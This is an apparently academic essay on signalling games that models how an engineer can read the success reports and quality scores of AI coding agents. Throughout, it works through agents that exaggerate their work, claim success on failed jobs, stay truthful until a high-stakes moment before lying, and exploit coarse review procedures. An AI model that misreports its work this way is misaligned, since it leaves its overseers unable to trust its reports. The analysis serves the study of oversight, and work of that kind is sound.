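Training receivers removes only the credulity loss. A course that taught naive engineers about the threshold would reduce their loss by 0.2 per job at h = 0.5 and would make no difference at h = 0.8. Engineers who missed the course would be no worse off, because the strategic senders already say yes about everything and cannot exaggerate further.

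### Changing the assumptions

Strategic senders may sometimes admit a fault, perhaps because training penalised some false claims. If they admit a share r of their faults, the proportion of faulty work that passes as correct falls from 1 − h to (1 − h)(1 − r). The break-even point for trust is 37.5%. At h = 0.5, strategic senders would have to admit only a quarter of their faults to reach it.

Strategic senders have no incentive within the game to admit that their work is faulty. If the engineer accepts work whenever the sender says yes, each strategic sender with faulty work gains by saying yes. Below the threshold, the sophisticated engineer therefore gets a payoff of 0 in every equilibrium. Any admissions from strategic senders must come from something outside the game, such as habits from training.

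Random answers would also help her, though less efficiently. Suppose that at h = 0.5 the strategic senders say no half the time, whether or not their work is correct. Out of 100 jobs, the engineer hears "yes" about 45 correct and 10 faulty ones, and accepting them earns 0.05 per job instead of −0.2. But she can no longer fully believe a no, since a third of the jobs she rejects are correct.

The example also assumes that honest and strategic senders are equally good at the work. If h stays at 0.5 and the overall rate at 60%, but honest senders get 80% of jobs right and strategic ones 40%, strategic senders produce 30 faulty jobs out of 100 instead of 20, and trusting all senders earns −0.6 per job. If the rates are swapped, strategic senders produce only 10 faulty jobs, and trusting all senders earns 0.2 per job, because the strategic senders have fewer faults to hide.

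For a single AI system, the more worrying link is between honesty and task difficulty. An agent might report truthfully on routine jobs but claim success on hard ones, which are also the ones it gets wrong. The h in the formula should therefore be the share of *faulty* jobs on which the sender tells the truth. Honest and dishonest senders both report success on correct jobs, so an overseer learns nothing about honesty from a long record of confirmed successes.

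Measuring h therefore takes many checks. The engineer has to check about 50 jobs to find 20 faulty ones. If the agent admitted the fault in 16 of those 20, her best estimate of h is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.94 and includes the threshold.

Misjudging h does her no harm if the estimate and the truth fall on the same side of 0.625. If she believes 0.7 and the truth is 0.5, she loses 0.2, as the naive engineer does, even though her reasoning is sophisticated. If she believes 0.6 and the truth is 0.8, she rejects everything and forgoes 0.28. At the extremes, she can lose 1 per job by trusting too much and forgo 0.6 by trusting too little.

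When she is merely unsure about h, only her average estimate matters, because the payoff from trust is linear in h. Suppose she thinks 0.3 and 0.9 are equally likely. The average is 0.6, so she should reject. Finding out which is true would be worth 0.22 per job, since half the time she would learn that h is 0.9 and could earn 0.44 by trusting.

### Do more honest senders always help?

In the yes-or-no example, raising h never hurts the receiver. A naive engineer gains 0.16 from each 0.1 increase in h. A sophisticated engineer gains nothing when h rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but gains 0.48 when it rises from 0.7 to 1. Economists call this pattern increasing returns to honesty, and it holds in some other signalling games.

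A receiver can do worse as honest senders become more common, as in a game from Basuchoudhary and Conlon's *Are People Sometimes Too Honest?* (2000). An employee with a problem decides whether to go to his supervisor, who can give advice but may also investigate whose fault the problem is. If he stays away, he gets 3 and the supervisor gets 2. An employee with a small problem always gains by going. One with a big problem gets 5 if she doesn't investigate and 0 if she does. The supervisor gets 5 if she advises on a small problem without investigating. On a big problem, she gets 4 if she investigates and 3 if she doesn't.

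Suppose 80% of problems are small. The supervisor then has no reason to investigate people who report a small problem. Dishonest employees with big problems call them small and get advice. Honest employees with big problems know they would reveal everything, so they stay away and their problems go unsolved. The supervisor's average payoff is 4.6 if nobody is honest and 4.4 if everybody is.

Basuchoudhary and Conlon propose that the receiver commit in advance to respond less harshly to bad news. If the supervisor promises to investigate slightly fewer than 40% of the big problems that employees admit to, honest employees come forward. Her average payoff then rises with honesty, from 4.6 to almost 4.68.

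This is a real objection to the simple view, but it applies only if the sender can avoid the receiver and the receiver can do something useful with bad news. It doesn't affect an engineer who demands an answer on every finished job, but it may affect one who lets agents choose when to ask for help and shuts down those that admit to trouble.

A different problem arises when the sender designs the report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) gives the example of a head of state who wants a firm to invest and commissions a report from the central bank. The bank's credibility is the probability that it carries out the report as announced. Otherwise, the head of state dictates the message. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad, and the firm can make a large investment, a small one or none.

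With full credibility, the leader commissions a report that is right only three times out of four. This is just accurate enough for the firm to make a large investment when the news is good, and the firm earns 1/4 on average, the same as with no report. With a credibility of 2/3, a report that vague would no longer persuade the firm, so the leader commissions one that reveals the state fully. The firm now earns 1/3 on average, even though the leader falsifies the report a third of the time. Lipnowski and colleagues call this effect productive mistrust.

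The bank is credible in the sense that it follows its announced procedure, which is a weaker condition than honesty as used here. The firm would earn 1/2 if the bank always told it the whole truth. Similarly, in the yes-or-no example, an agent could always follow its stated reporting rule and still leave the engineer with 0, if its developer wrote the rule to get as much work accepted as possible. Under the best rule for that purpose, the agent says yes to all 60 correct jobs and to 15 of the 40 faulty ones, which makes a yes exactly 80% reliable. The engineer avoids this outcome by writing the question herself and insisting on a true answer to it.

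Honesty can also be a matter of degree. *Informal communication* (Olszewski, 2004) studies a sender who cares about being seen as honest and a receiver who has some information of her own. If the sender cares enough, the only equilibrium is one that reveals the sender's information, which rules out babbling. For this, the receiver may have to ask for information that she doesn't need for her decision. If the sender cares less, asking for this extra information may create an incentive to lie.

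An engineer who has watched part of a test run might ask an agent how many warnings appeared, just to check the answer against what she saw. This could plausibly backfire if an agent whose true answer is unusual gives the expected one instead because it looks more honest. Rewarding an AI system for seeming truthful could have the same effect.

The remaining question is whether well-meaning senders should be literally honest. Kim and Pogach (2014), in *Honesty vs. advocacy*, compare two populations of senders. In one, some senders always reveal the state and the rest are biased. In the other, the honest senders are replaced by strategic, unbiased ones, who choose whatever message leads the receiver to the best action. Either population can give the receiver the higher maximum payoff, depending on the parameters.

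An unbiased strategic sender can be more helpful than a literal one. In a variation on the example, suppose an agent is 70% sure its work is correct and may answer only yes or no. The literal answer is presumably yes, since the work is more likely correct than not. An agent that knows the engineer's stakes and shares her interests would say no, because accepting such work loses 0.5 on average.

Literal senders can rule out babbling, which remains an equilibrium if 80% of senders are unbiased but strategic. If 80% are literally honest, at least 86% of yeses are true whatever the others do, so the overseer would be wrong to ignore a yes. Kim and Pogach compare the best outcomes in each population, so their result doesn't depend on the risk of babbling. But that risk gives an overseer who can't count on the best outcome a reason to prefer literal reports, and to ask for a probability when yes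 or no is too coarse.

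## Honest senders and naive receivers in the same game

Honest agents and agents that exaggerate their work may report to the same team of engineers, some of whom believe whatever they read. The honest agents and naive engineers then affect each other. The naive engineers reward strategic agents for exaggerating, and the honest agents make the exaggeration harder to detect, because any high score might be true.

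*Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission*, which lets the sender be honest or the receiver naive, concludes that reports are inflated but detailed. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, studies a game in which the sender is honest with probability h and the receiver is naive with probability q. The two are independent, so an honest sender is no more likely than a strategic one to meet a naive receiver. Both players know h and q, but neither knows which kind of player the other is.

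In Chen and colleagues' game, states and messages both range from 0 to 1. The inflation rule comes from the strategic sender's expected loss, with losses squared. Honest senders affect the game through s(m), the sophisticated receiver's action after message m, because a sophisticated engineer who reads 0.8 has to allow that the work may be that good.

Chen characterises the message-monotone equilibria of this game, in which a strategic sender does not randomise and never sends a lower message in a higher state. The definition does not require the receiver to take a higher action after a higher message.

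### Exaggeration, scepticism and clustering

In Chen's equilibria strategic senders exaggerate and sophisticated receivers are sceptical. A simplified calculation, which is not Chen's, shows how the two fit together. Imagine a very long scale on which every state is equally likely, and consider reports far from both ends. Suppose each strategic agent adds k to the true quality. A report of m then comes either from an honest agent with work of quality m, with probability h, or from a strategic agent with work of quality m − k. The sophisticated engineer takes the average:

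s(m) = hm + (1 − h)(m − k) = m − (1 − h)k.

Put this into the sender's loss, differentiate, and require that the sender be content with m = x + k. The result is

q(k − b) + (1 − q)(hk − b) = 0, or k = b/(q + h − qh).

The denominator is the probability that at least one of the two players is literal. With no honest senders, the formula reduces to b/q. Honest senders reduce inflation because sophisticated engineers partly believe what they read, so an agent that exaggerates too far overshoots with them as well as with naive engineers.

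The engineer's discount of (1 − h)k is a compromise that is wrong for every single report. She underrates honest agents and overrates strategic ones. For b = 0.1 and q = 0.5:

| Honest share h | Inflation k | Sophisticated loss | Naive loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

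A few honest agents make a sophisticated engineer slightly worse off. She can correct for exaggeration exactly if every agent exaggerates by the same amount, but not if some are honest and she can't tell which. Naive engineers gain much more than she loses, so the average loss still falls as more agents are honest.

When the reporting scale has a maximum, agents with good work can exaggerate only up to that limit. Chen finds that messages cluster, and Chen and colleagues note that senders in states close to 1, where the work is nearly perfect, all send the highest message. This also happens with naive receivers and no honest senders. Once honest senders are added, those with perfect work send the highest message too, so their reports look the same as the exaggerated ones.

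### When a bolder claim gets a smaller response

Chen's most surprising finding is that a sophisticated receiver may respond to a more aggressive claim with a more moderate action. The following example is made up and does not come from her paper.

Code is worthless (quality 0) with probability 0.6, half right (1/2) with probability 0.3 and perfect (1) with probability 0.1. An agent can report any of these three values. Let h = 0.5, q = 0.5 and b = 1. This bias b is so large that even an agent with worthless code wants the engineer to treat the code as perfect. Suppose every strategic agent reports 1.

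Out of 1,000 jobs, honest agents do 500 and report 300 zeros, 150 halves and 50 ones. Strategic agents do the other 500, with the same mix of quality, but report 1 every time. The engineer sees 550 reports of 1. Of these jobs, 100 are perfect (50 from each group), 150 are half right and 300 are worthless, so their average quality is (100 + 75)/550, or about 0.32. Every report of 1/2 is true because only honest agents send it. A sophisticated engineer therefore estimates quality at 0.5 after a report of 1/2, but at only 0.32 after a report of 1.

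It may seem that a strategic agent should then say 1/2. For an agent with worthless code, that report leads every engineer to choose 0.5, which misses the agent's ideal of 1 by 0.5 and costs it 0.25. If it reports 1, naive engineers choose exactly what it wants and sophisticated ones miss by 0.68, for an expected loss of 0.23. Reporting 1 is slightly better. These are the expected losses for all the strategic agent's options:

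| True quality | Reports 0 | Reports 1/2 | Reports 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 1/2 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.25 | 1.91 |

The pattern is an equilibrium. Reporting 1 gives the smallest loss in every row. The sophisticated engineer can't improve on her responses either, since each one equals the average quality behind the message, and the literal players have no choices to make.

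Strategic agents report 1 instead of 0.5 because naive engineers then respond with 1 instead of 0.5, which makes up for a worse response from sophisticated engineers. As the share of naive engineers, q, falls, reporting 1 stops being worthwhile first for agents with worthless code. Their expected loss from reporting 1 is (1 − q) × 0.465, which exceeds the 0.25 they would lose by reporting 0.5 once q falls below about 0.46. Agents with half-right code would switch only below 0.35, and those with perfect code only below 0.32.

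When q falls below 0.46, some agents with worthless code report "1/2" instead of "1". At q = 0.4, about 4% of them do so. This lowers the sophisticated engineers' response to "1/2" to 0.46 and raises their response to "1" slightly to 0.33, which makes the two reports equally good for agents with worthless code. This is also an equilibrium, though not a message-monotone one in Chen's sense, because these agents randomise. The response to "1" is still smaller than the response to "1/2", but the gap narrows as q falls, and both responses are 0.36 when there are no naive engineers.

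The effect also disappears when enough agents are honest. If strategic agents always report 1, the average quality behind that report reaches 0.5 when five sixths of agents are honest. Above that share, the sophisticated engineer responds more strongly to the bolder claim.

With the original numbers, sophisticated engineers lose 0.082 on average and naive ones lose 0.338. An engineer who ignored the reports and always chose the average quality, 0.25, would lose 0.113. Reading the reports therefore leaves an engineer worse off unless they know that the top score is the least trustworthy. Many review procedures send the lowest-scoring work to a human and let the highest-scoring work through. In this example, only the work that scored 1 is of uncertain quality, so checking any other report would reveal nothing new.

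### What happens as literal players disappear

Chen also reports that, in the limit as h and q shrink towards zero, the outcome corresponds to a most informative equilibrium of the original Crawford-Sobel game, and senders use only the top messages.

The two-interval equilibrium at b = 0.1 has its cut at 0.3. If a very small share of the population are literal players, the equilibrium's two messages are the two highest on the scale. For example, if agents can describe their work as poor, fair, good, very good or excellent, those whose work is below 0.3 say "very good" and the rest say "excellent". A sophisticated engineer knows that "very good" means about 0.15.

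The result looks inconsistent at first. An honest agent with work of quality 0.1 reports 0.1, however rare honest agents are. If a sophisticated engineer believed that report, a dishonest agent with worthless code would send it too and get exactly the 0.1 it wants, instead of the 0.15 it gets by saying "very good".

A small number of strategic agents can close this gap. Suppose a few with nearly worthless code report middling scores, with just enough of them at each score to lower the engineer's response to 0.05. An agent with worthless code has no reason to join them, because 0.05 and 0.15 are equally far from the 0.1 it wants. A rough calculation for the standard example suggests that this takes about nine such agents for every honest one. If one agent in 10,000 is honest, fewer than one strategic agent in a thousand has to report a middling score, and the rest can report scores at the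 top of the scale.

The same device cannot sustain babbling, under which an agent whose code is worthless gets a response 0.4 away from its ideal. To keep that agent from trying another message, the engineer would have to respond to every other message with something below −0.3, but no amount of contamination can bring her estimate of quality below 0.

### The "no incentive to separate" condition

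Babbling at b = 0.1 fails Chen and colleagues' "no incentive to separate" (NITS) test, which requires that a sender in the lowest state not gain by revealing it. The test concerns the lowest state because the sender always wants the receiver to think the state is higher than it is. No sender should want the receiver to think the state is the lowest, so an equilibrium is suspect if a sender in that state would gain by revealing it.

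In the standard example, an equilibrium passes the test if its lowest interval is no longer than 4b. If that interval has length L, the receiver responds to it with L/2. The sender in state 0 wants b and would get 0 by revealing itself, so it is content with L/2 as long as L/2 is no more than 2b.

If an equilibrium fails the test, a more informative one also exists. Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, so when the lowest is longer than 4b, shortening all the intervals equally makes room for another beneath them. For example, when b = 0.05, 4b is 0.2, and the two-interval equilibrium, with lengths 0.4 and 0.6, fails. Shortening both intervals by 0.067 makes room for a new lowest interval of 0.133, which is 0.2 shorter than the next one. This gives the three-interval equilibrium, with cuts at 0.13 and 0.47. Its lowest interval is shorter than 0.2, so the equilibrium passes and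 has no room for a fourth interval. Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium that fails always leaves room for one with more intervals, and that under a regularity condition, which the standard example meets, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

The name "most informative" is a little misleading, as they point out, because adding intervals does not simply subdivide the old ones. At b = 0.05, two intervals separate a state of 0.35 from one of 0.45, but three intervals group them together. The receiver does better with more intervals only on average. The players also do not all prefer the same equilibrium, so one cannot argue that they would simply agree on one. At b = 0.1, an agent with work of quality 0.4 prefers babbling, because it wants the engineer to choose 0.5 and babbling leads to that choice.

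Several equilibria can pass when there are only a few possible states. Chen and colleagues consider states 0, 1/2 and 1 with equal probabilities and a bias below 1/4. Babbling fails, but full revelation passes, and so does an equilibrium in which the sender reveals state 0 but does not distinguish between the other two.

### Why the perturbed game passes the test

The proof in Chen and colleagues covers any positive h and q, so the condition holds before the limit as well as in it. The proof is by contradiction, starting from a supposed message-monotone equilibrium in which a strategic agent with worthless code would prefer that the engineer knew the truth.

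This agent must be reporting 0. If it reported anything higher, every other strategic agent would also report above 0, since better work never leads to a lower report. Only honest agents with worthless code would then report 0. If this agent switched to reporting 0, both kinds of engineer would choose 0, and by assumption the agent would be better off.

The agent with worthless code cannot be the only one reporting 0, or the engineer would know its code was worthless. So all strategic agents whose code quality is between 0 and some cutoff report 0. Sophisticated engineers respond with an average that is too high even for the agent with worthless code.

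Some strategic agents must send reports just above 0. If none did, engineers would believe those reports, and the agent with worthless code would much rather send one and have its code judged almost worthless than stay in its pool. By monotonicity, the strategic agents that send these reports are the ones just above the cut.

An agent exactly at the cut wants higher actions than it gets. Naive engineers would choose a higher action after a slightly higher report, so this agent is content to report 0 only if sophisticated engineers would choose a lower one. But the agent with worthless code would benefit from both changes. It wants naive engineers, who choose 0 when they read 0, to go a little higher, and it wants sophisticated engineers, who overrate its code because it is pooled with better code, to go lower. This agent would therefore switch to the slightly higher report, so the assumed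 pattern is not an equilibrium.

The proof thus relies on the sophisticated receiver's falling response, which looked like an oddity in the three-state example. Chen and colleagues need a second assumption, that higher messages lead to higher actions, only in a variant where the sender faces a small penalty for lying. As that penalty shrinks to zero, the same condition selects the equilibrium, but they do not know whether other equilibria could survive without both assumptions.

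### How much depends on monotone reports

The proof twice uses the assumption that better work never leads to a lower report. Without it, strategic agents of every quality might scatter their reports across the whole scale. An engineer who read 0.1 would then learn almost nothing, because honest reports of 0.1 would be rare among the strategic ones. Babbling could therefore survive even with a few honest agents. For a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, Chen and colleagues say that every equilibrium of the original game, including babbling, is the limit of equilibria with literal players if non-monotone reports are allowed. Monotonicity is not enough without literal players either, because monotone behaviour can produce every Crawford-Sobel outcome when all players are strategic.

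So literal players select the informative equilibrium only if strategic senders also tend to use higher scores for better work. That habit seems natural for anyone who has learned a language in which "excellent" means more than "good", and a model trained on human text has presumably picked it up. But it is still an assumption, and it concerns the players whose use of words is in doubt.

Some support comes from evidence that agents can show. Chen and colleagues suppose that a sender can prove its state is no higher than it really is. A coding agent can often do this, since one failing test proves a fault. An agent with worthless code would use such evidence to overturn any equilibrium that fails the selection test, while equilibria that pass would be unaffected. Proof in the other direction would be far more powerful, but passing tests rarely provide it. If agents could prove that their work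 was no worse than it really is, those with perfect work would do so, then the next best would have to, and so on down until every agent had revealed its quality.

A second argument does not depend on literal players. Gordon and colleagues require both sides to behave monotonically and let them take turns responding optimally to each other. Suppose b = 0.1, there are two messages, and every agent starts out saying "high". The engineer answers "high" with 0.5. Monotonicity ties the unused word "low" to the lowest state, so she would answer it with 0. Agents below 0.15 now do better to say "low". As she adjusts her answers, the cut moves up to 0.225, then to 0.2625, and approaches 0.3. If every agent starts out saying "low", the cut moves down through 0.65 and 0.475 and approaches the same value. Babbling is therefore unstable from either start. Training also adjusts an AI system's reports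 step by step to how readers respond, though much less neatly. Because the argument assumes monotonicity, it rules out the falling response that Chen found, so it cannot replace her analysis when literal players are common.

Other small changes to the model instead make persuasion harder. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) gives senders private quirks in their preferences over what the receiver does. If the sender's preferences are independent of the state, persuasion is generically impossible, even in games where it would work if the receiver knew those preferences exactly. *Robust Communication* (2025) explains that the quirk alone determines the message, so the only equilibria that survive resemble babbling. This threatens the seller's credible comparison of two goods. An agent that slightly prefers to have one module accepted, for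 reasons unrelated to quality, would name that module whatever its faults. Persuasion may survive if the sender's preferences depend at least slightly on the state. Honest agents report the state regardless of their preferences, so a known share of them keeps the reports informative even when strategic agents have such quirks.

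## Whether a naive receiver can learn to correct the reports

The sophisticated engineer in these models knows from the start how much agents exaggerate and how many of them are honest. A naive engineer doesn't, but she could find out by reviewing some of the work and comparing it with the reports.

An engineer reading agents' reports may want to learn several things. To learn the quality of one piece of work from one report, she needs to know how senders behave. To learn the average inflation, she needs a sample of checked reports. To learn which agents inflate, she has to check each agent separately. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others, since she can know the average inflation precisely and still be wrong about every report she reads.

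The numerical examples below are illustrations worked out from stated assumptions, except where the text credits them to a paper.

### A sender with a fixed rule

Suppose an agent always reports the quality of its work as 0.2 higher than it is, whatever the engineer does with the report. If she takes the reports literally, her estimate is 0.2 too high every time, and her loss is 0.04.

She measures the inflation by reviewing the code from randomly chosen finished jobs and comparing her verdicts with the reported scores. If her reviews were exact, one would be enough. If they are right on average but have a standard deviation of 0.1, her estimate of the inflation has an expected squared error of 0.01/n after n reviews, so subtracting the estimate cuts her loss from 0.04 to 0.01 after one review, 0.0025 after four and 0.0004 after 25. She does not need to know the agent's bias or how many other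 receivers are naive.

Reports at the top of the scale need a separate correction. If scores stop at 1, the agent reports 1 for all work above 0.8. When every quality is equally likely, the average inflation is 0.18, because the best work leaves less room for exaggeration. If the engineer subtracts 0.18 from every report, she rates top-scoring work at 0.82, although its average quality is 0.9. Subtracting 0.1 from a report of 1 and 0.2 from any other report reduces her loss from 0.0023 to 0.0007. No correction can remove the remaining loss, because the agent gives the same report for all work above 0.8.

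The sample also has to resemble the reports she will later correct. She discovers bugs in code she merged but rarely in code she threw away, so from experience alone she learns mostly about high scores.

### A sender that adapts

Now suppose the agent knows how the engineer reads its reports and wants her to choose x + b, with b = 0.1. In the first round she believes the reports, so the agent adds 0.1 to x. She measures this inflation accurately and subtracts 0.1 in the second round, so the agent adds 0.2. In the third round she subtracts 0.2 and the agent adds 0.3. The inflation keeps growing by b each round, and she always errs by b because she is correcting for the previous round's inflation.

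If the scale had no maximum, this could continue forever at a loss of 0.01 per report, the same as if she had never checked anything. With a maximum of 1, more and more agents reach the top score and so send the same report. The table is based on the assumptions that every quality is equally likely and that she subtracts the same amount from every report.

| Round | Inflation below the top | Share of jobs reported as 1 | Loss with last round's discount | Loss if she knew this round's pattern |
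|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.009 | below 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 30% | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.117 | 0.043 |
| 10 | – | 100% | 0.243 | 0.083 |

From the eighth round on, the receiver would do better to ignore the reports and accept a loss of 0.083. In the tenth round, every job gets a score of 1 and she subtracts 0.9, so she treats all work as nearly worthless.

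A less mechanical learner would avoid the worst of this, because she could work out what each score means separately, as she did for the top score of the fixed sender. If both sides then took turns responding optimally, as in the process Gordon and colleagues describe, the reports would probably settle into a few clusters near the top of the scale. In the two-interval equilibrium her loss would be 0.031, still three times what she lost when she believed every report.

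The chase also ends if some receivers never learn. Let a share q go on taking reports literally while the rest subtract last round's inflation. The agent now has to avoid overshooting with the naive receivers, and its best choice is

next inflation = b + (1 − q) × current inflation.

With b = 0.1 and q = 0.5, inflation rises from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 and approaches 0.2, while the learners' error halves each round. The limit equals b/q, the inflation rule of Kartik and colleagues, so receivers can reach the equilibrium in that paper by trial and error. An engineer can therefore catch up with an adapting agent if enough of her colleagues stay credulous, but if they all learn as she does, her correction stays one step behind the agent's inflation.

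Adaptation does even more damage when the sender cares a great deal about the future. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2020) studies a principal who learns about an agent from a noisy performance measure, which the agent can secretly manipulate at a cost. The relationship often ends just after a spike in expected performance. Too much transparency can inhibit learning, and the measure becomes uninformative as both players become extremely patient.

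### Thinking ahead instead of learning

Players can also reason through these steps before anyone sends a report. In level-k reasoning, each player thinks one step beyond what it expects of the other. A level-0 receiver takes reports literally. A level-1 sender expects such a receiver and adds b to the true value. A level-1 receiver expects that sender and subtracts b from the report. A level-2 sender expects that receiver and adds 2b.

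A receiver reads the report correctly only if her level matches the sender's. Her action is 2b too high if she is at level 1 and the sender is at level 3, and 2b too low if the levels are reversed, so thinking too far ahead can hurt her as much as not thinking far enough ahead. Nothing in the theory makes the levels match, because each player acts on a guess about the other. In the learning version, the engineer is always exactly one level behind, because her data are one round old.

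Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, discusses game-theoretic models of deception and gullibility. Kartik and colleagues credit him with the first analysis of how bounded rationality affects communication, though in a game where players announce their intentions rather than facts they know.

### Correct averages and wrong beliefs

An engineer can also keep making the same mistake after she has learned all she can from her data. *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (Jehiel, 2026) models people who learn from summary statistics. Each player sorts situations into groups, learns how others behave on average in each group, and expects that behaviour in every situation in the group. In equilibrium the averages are correct, but only a player who puts each situation in its own group is sure to have correct expectations about every situation.

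Suppose an agent inflates its score by 0.1 on routine jobs and by 0.5 on critical ones, and nine jobs in ten are routine. The average inflation is 0.14. An engineer who knows only this average subtracts 0.14 from every score, which leaves her estimates 0.04 too low on routine jobs and 0.36 too high on critical ones. Her average squared error falls from 0.034 to 0.014, so the correction looks like a success, but most of the inflation remains on critical jobs, where mistakes probably matter most. More checks would only confirm the 0.14 average. Frequent situations count for more in the average, so people extrapolate from common cases to rare ones, as Jehiel points out.

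Separate averages would solve the problem, but each would use fewer checks. One reason Jehiel gives for coarse groups is that people have less to learn. In this example, the finer grouping is clearly worth it. About two of 20 randomly picked jobs will be critical, and two reviews are enough to estimate the inflation on critical jobs with a standard error of 0.07, far less than the overall average's error of 0.36. If there were dozens of job types with nearly the same inflation, she would do better to pool them.

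A strategic sender can exploit a receiver who knows how senders behave on average but not how they behave in each situation. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005) defines deception as choosing actions to induce mistaken inferences and then taking advantage of them. It illustrates this with the popular belief that liars avoid eye contact. In the example, people who are not manipulative always look others in the eye, while manipulative people do so only when they have something to gain. An observer who knows only how often each type makes eye contact overall finds it reassuring even when a manipulative person has something to gain and would make eye contact too.

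The same thing could happen with coding agents. Suppose half of them are honest and always attach a detailed list of known weaknesses. The others attach a harmless-looking list only when the engineer has a decision to make, which is the case for 20% of jobs. The engineer has learned that honest agents attach a list every time and strategic ones 20% of the time. By Ettinger and Jehiel's formula, when she sees a list she thinks the agent is honest with probability

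0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.83.

On the jobs where she has a decision to make, every agent attaches a list, so the true probability is still 0.5. If she trusts an agent once she is 80% sure of it, the list is enough to persuade her. The trick stops working once decisions make up more than a quarter of jobs, because strategic agents then attach lists so often that her belief stays below 80%.

Ettinger and Jehiel also point to the Grimms' tale in which a wolf gets past seven young goats by softening his voice and whitening his paw. The goats rely on signs that are generally good, but they forget that they have told the wolf what those signs are. The published version, *A Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2010), uses the approach as a formal account of the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to underrate how much behaviour depends on the situation.

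There is experimental evidence that people make this mistake. In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) paired each receiver with one sender for 20 periods. The fifth period counted more than the others. Some senders were benevolent and always told the truth, while the rest had interests opposed to the receiver's. After each period the receiver learned whether the sender had lied. About a quarter of the time, hostile senders told the truth until the fifth period and then lied. This earned them more on average than the other strategies observed, and most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious than usual in the fifth period.

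Coarse learning explains the receivers' mistake. Suppose 20% of senders are benevolent and the others lie in half of all periods. A receiver who knows only these averages raises her estimate that the sender is benevolent to 80% after four true statements, because a sender that lied at random would rarely tell the truth four times in a row. But a hostile sender that is waiting for the fifth period always tells the truth in the first four. Ettinger and Jehiel found that their theory could account for the results if three quarters of the subjects reasoned coarsely. Feedback after every report was evidently not enough to make most receivers consider the key period separately.

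### Honest and inflating senders together

Suppose half of the agents are honest, the other half add 0.2 to the true value, and neither half changes its behaviour. The reports are anonymous. An engineer who takes them literally makes no error on honest reports and is 0.2 too high on inflated ones, so her mean squared error is 0.02. If she measures the average inflation, 0.1, and subtracts it from every report, she is 0.1 too low on honest reports and 0.1 too high on inflated ones. Her mean squared error falls to 0.01.

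If a share h of senders is honest and the rest add k to their reports, a receiver who takes the reports literally has a loss of (1 − h)k². Subtracting the average inflation leaves a loss of h(1 − h)k², which removes a share 1 − h of the original. With k = 0.2, this correction cuts the loss from 0.036 to 0.0036 when nine in ten senders inflate, but only from 0.004 to 0.0036 when one in ten does. The remaining loss is the variance of inflation across senders. With more anonymous reports, the receiver can estimate this variance more precisely but cannot reduce it, whereas checking each sender separately could distinguish honest senders from those that inflate.

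Knowing how good the work usually is helps her a little. Suppose quality averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A very high report is then more likely than usual to be inflated. The best straight-line correction starts from 0.6 and adds 0.8 times the difference between the report and the average report of 0.7. After a report of 0.9 she estimates 0.76 instead of the 0.8 that subtraction alone would give, and her loss falls from 0.01 to 0.008. Subtraction alone is the best straight-line correction only if she has no idea beforehand how good the work will be.

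Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, analyse this problem for senders who differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody drew conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can go beyond that action. For a coding agent, the natural action would be the score it would report if nothing depended on the score. The receiver sees only the reported score, and a high one can come from good work or from skill at inflating. As the stakes rise, the receiver learns more from the reports about gaming ability and less about natural actions.

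In the example, if higher stakes led the inflating half to add 0.4 instead of 0.2, the loss that subtraction cannot remove would rise from 0.01 to 0.04. Frankel and Kartik also find that showing the senders' actions to more observers can leave the existing observers less well informed. For example, an agent's scores might be useful to an engineer but become less informative once her company also uses them to decide which agents to keep.

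Frankel and Kartik's companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), models a receiver who re-estimates her rule as senders respond to it. She sets her action equal to a constant plus a weight times the report. Each sender inflates its report in proportion to that weight and to its own gaming ability. She loses information because gaming ability differs between senders. If it were the same for all of them, she could correct for the inflation by adjusting the constant and would lose no information.

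In their main numerical example, quality and gaming ability are unrelated and vary equally. A naive receiver, who estimated her rule when nothing depended on the reports, uses a weight of 1. By the paper's formula, re-estimating moves the weight to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and it settles at 0.68, where the rule fits the data that it generates. If ignoring the reports costs 1, this rule costs about 0.32, while a weight of 1 also costs 1, even after she has removed the average inflation. (A receiver who could commit in advance to reacting less would do slightly better, with a weight of 0.59.)

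So this receiver's learning settles down, while the engineer facing the adapting agent never caught up, because the two kinds of sender want different things. Frankel and Kartik's senders always want a higher action and stop inflating only because inflating further would hurt them. Subtracting a constant from every report gives them no reason to inflate more. The adapting agent aims for one particular action, x + b, so it makes up for whatever the engineer subtracts. An AI system trained to get the highest score it can without a penalty would resemble Frankel and Kartik's senders, while one rewarded for leaving engineers with a slightly rosy view would resemble the adapting agent.

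As with yes-or-no reports, correction is harder if the senders that inflate also do poorer work. Frankel and Kartik find this plausible for online shops, since a seller who pays for fake reviews may also sell a worse product. In an extreme case, honest agents deliver work of quality 0.8 and report 0.8, while the others deliver work of quality 0.6 and inflate their reports by 0.2. Every report is then 0.8, so no correction can recover the difference in quality.

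### When everyone learns the average

The mixed example changes if the inflating half adapts. Let b = 0.1 and h = 0.5. While all engineers believe the reports, strategic agents add 0.1, and the mean squared error is 0.005. The engineers then learn to subtract the average inflation of 0.05, so the strategic agents add 0.15. The discount then rises to 0.075 and the inflation to 0.175, and the process settles at a discount of 0.1 and an inflation of 0.2, the values at the start of the mixed example. The mean squared error is then 0.01, so learning to subtract the average has doubled it.

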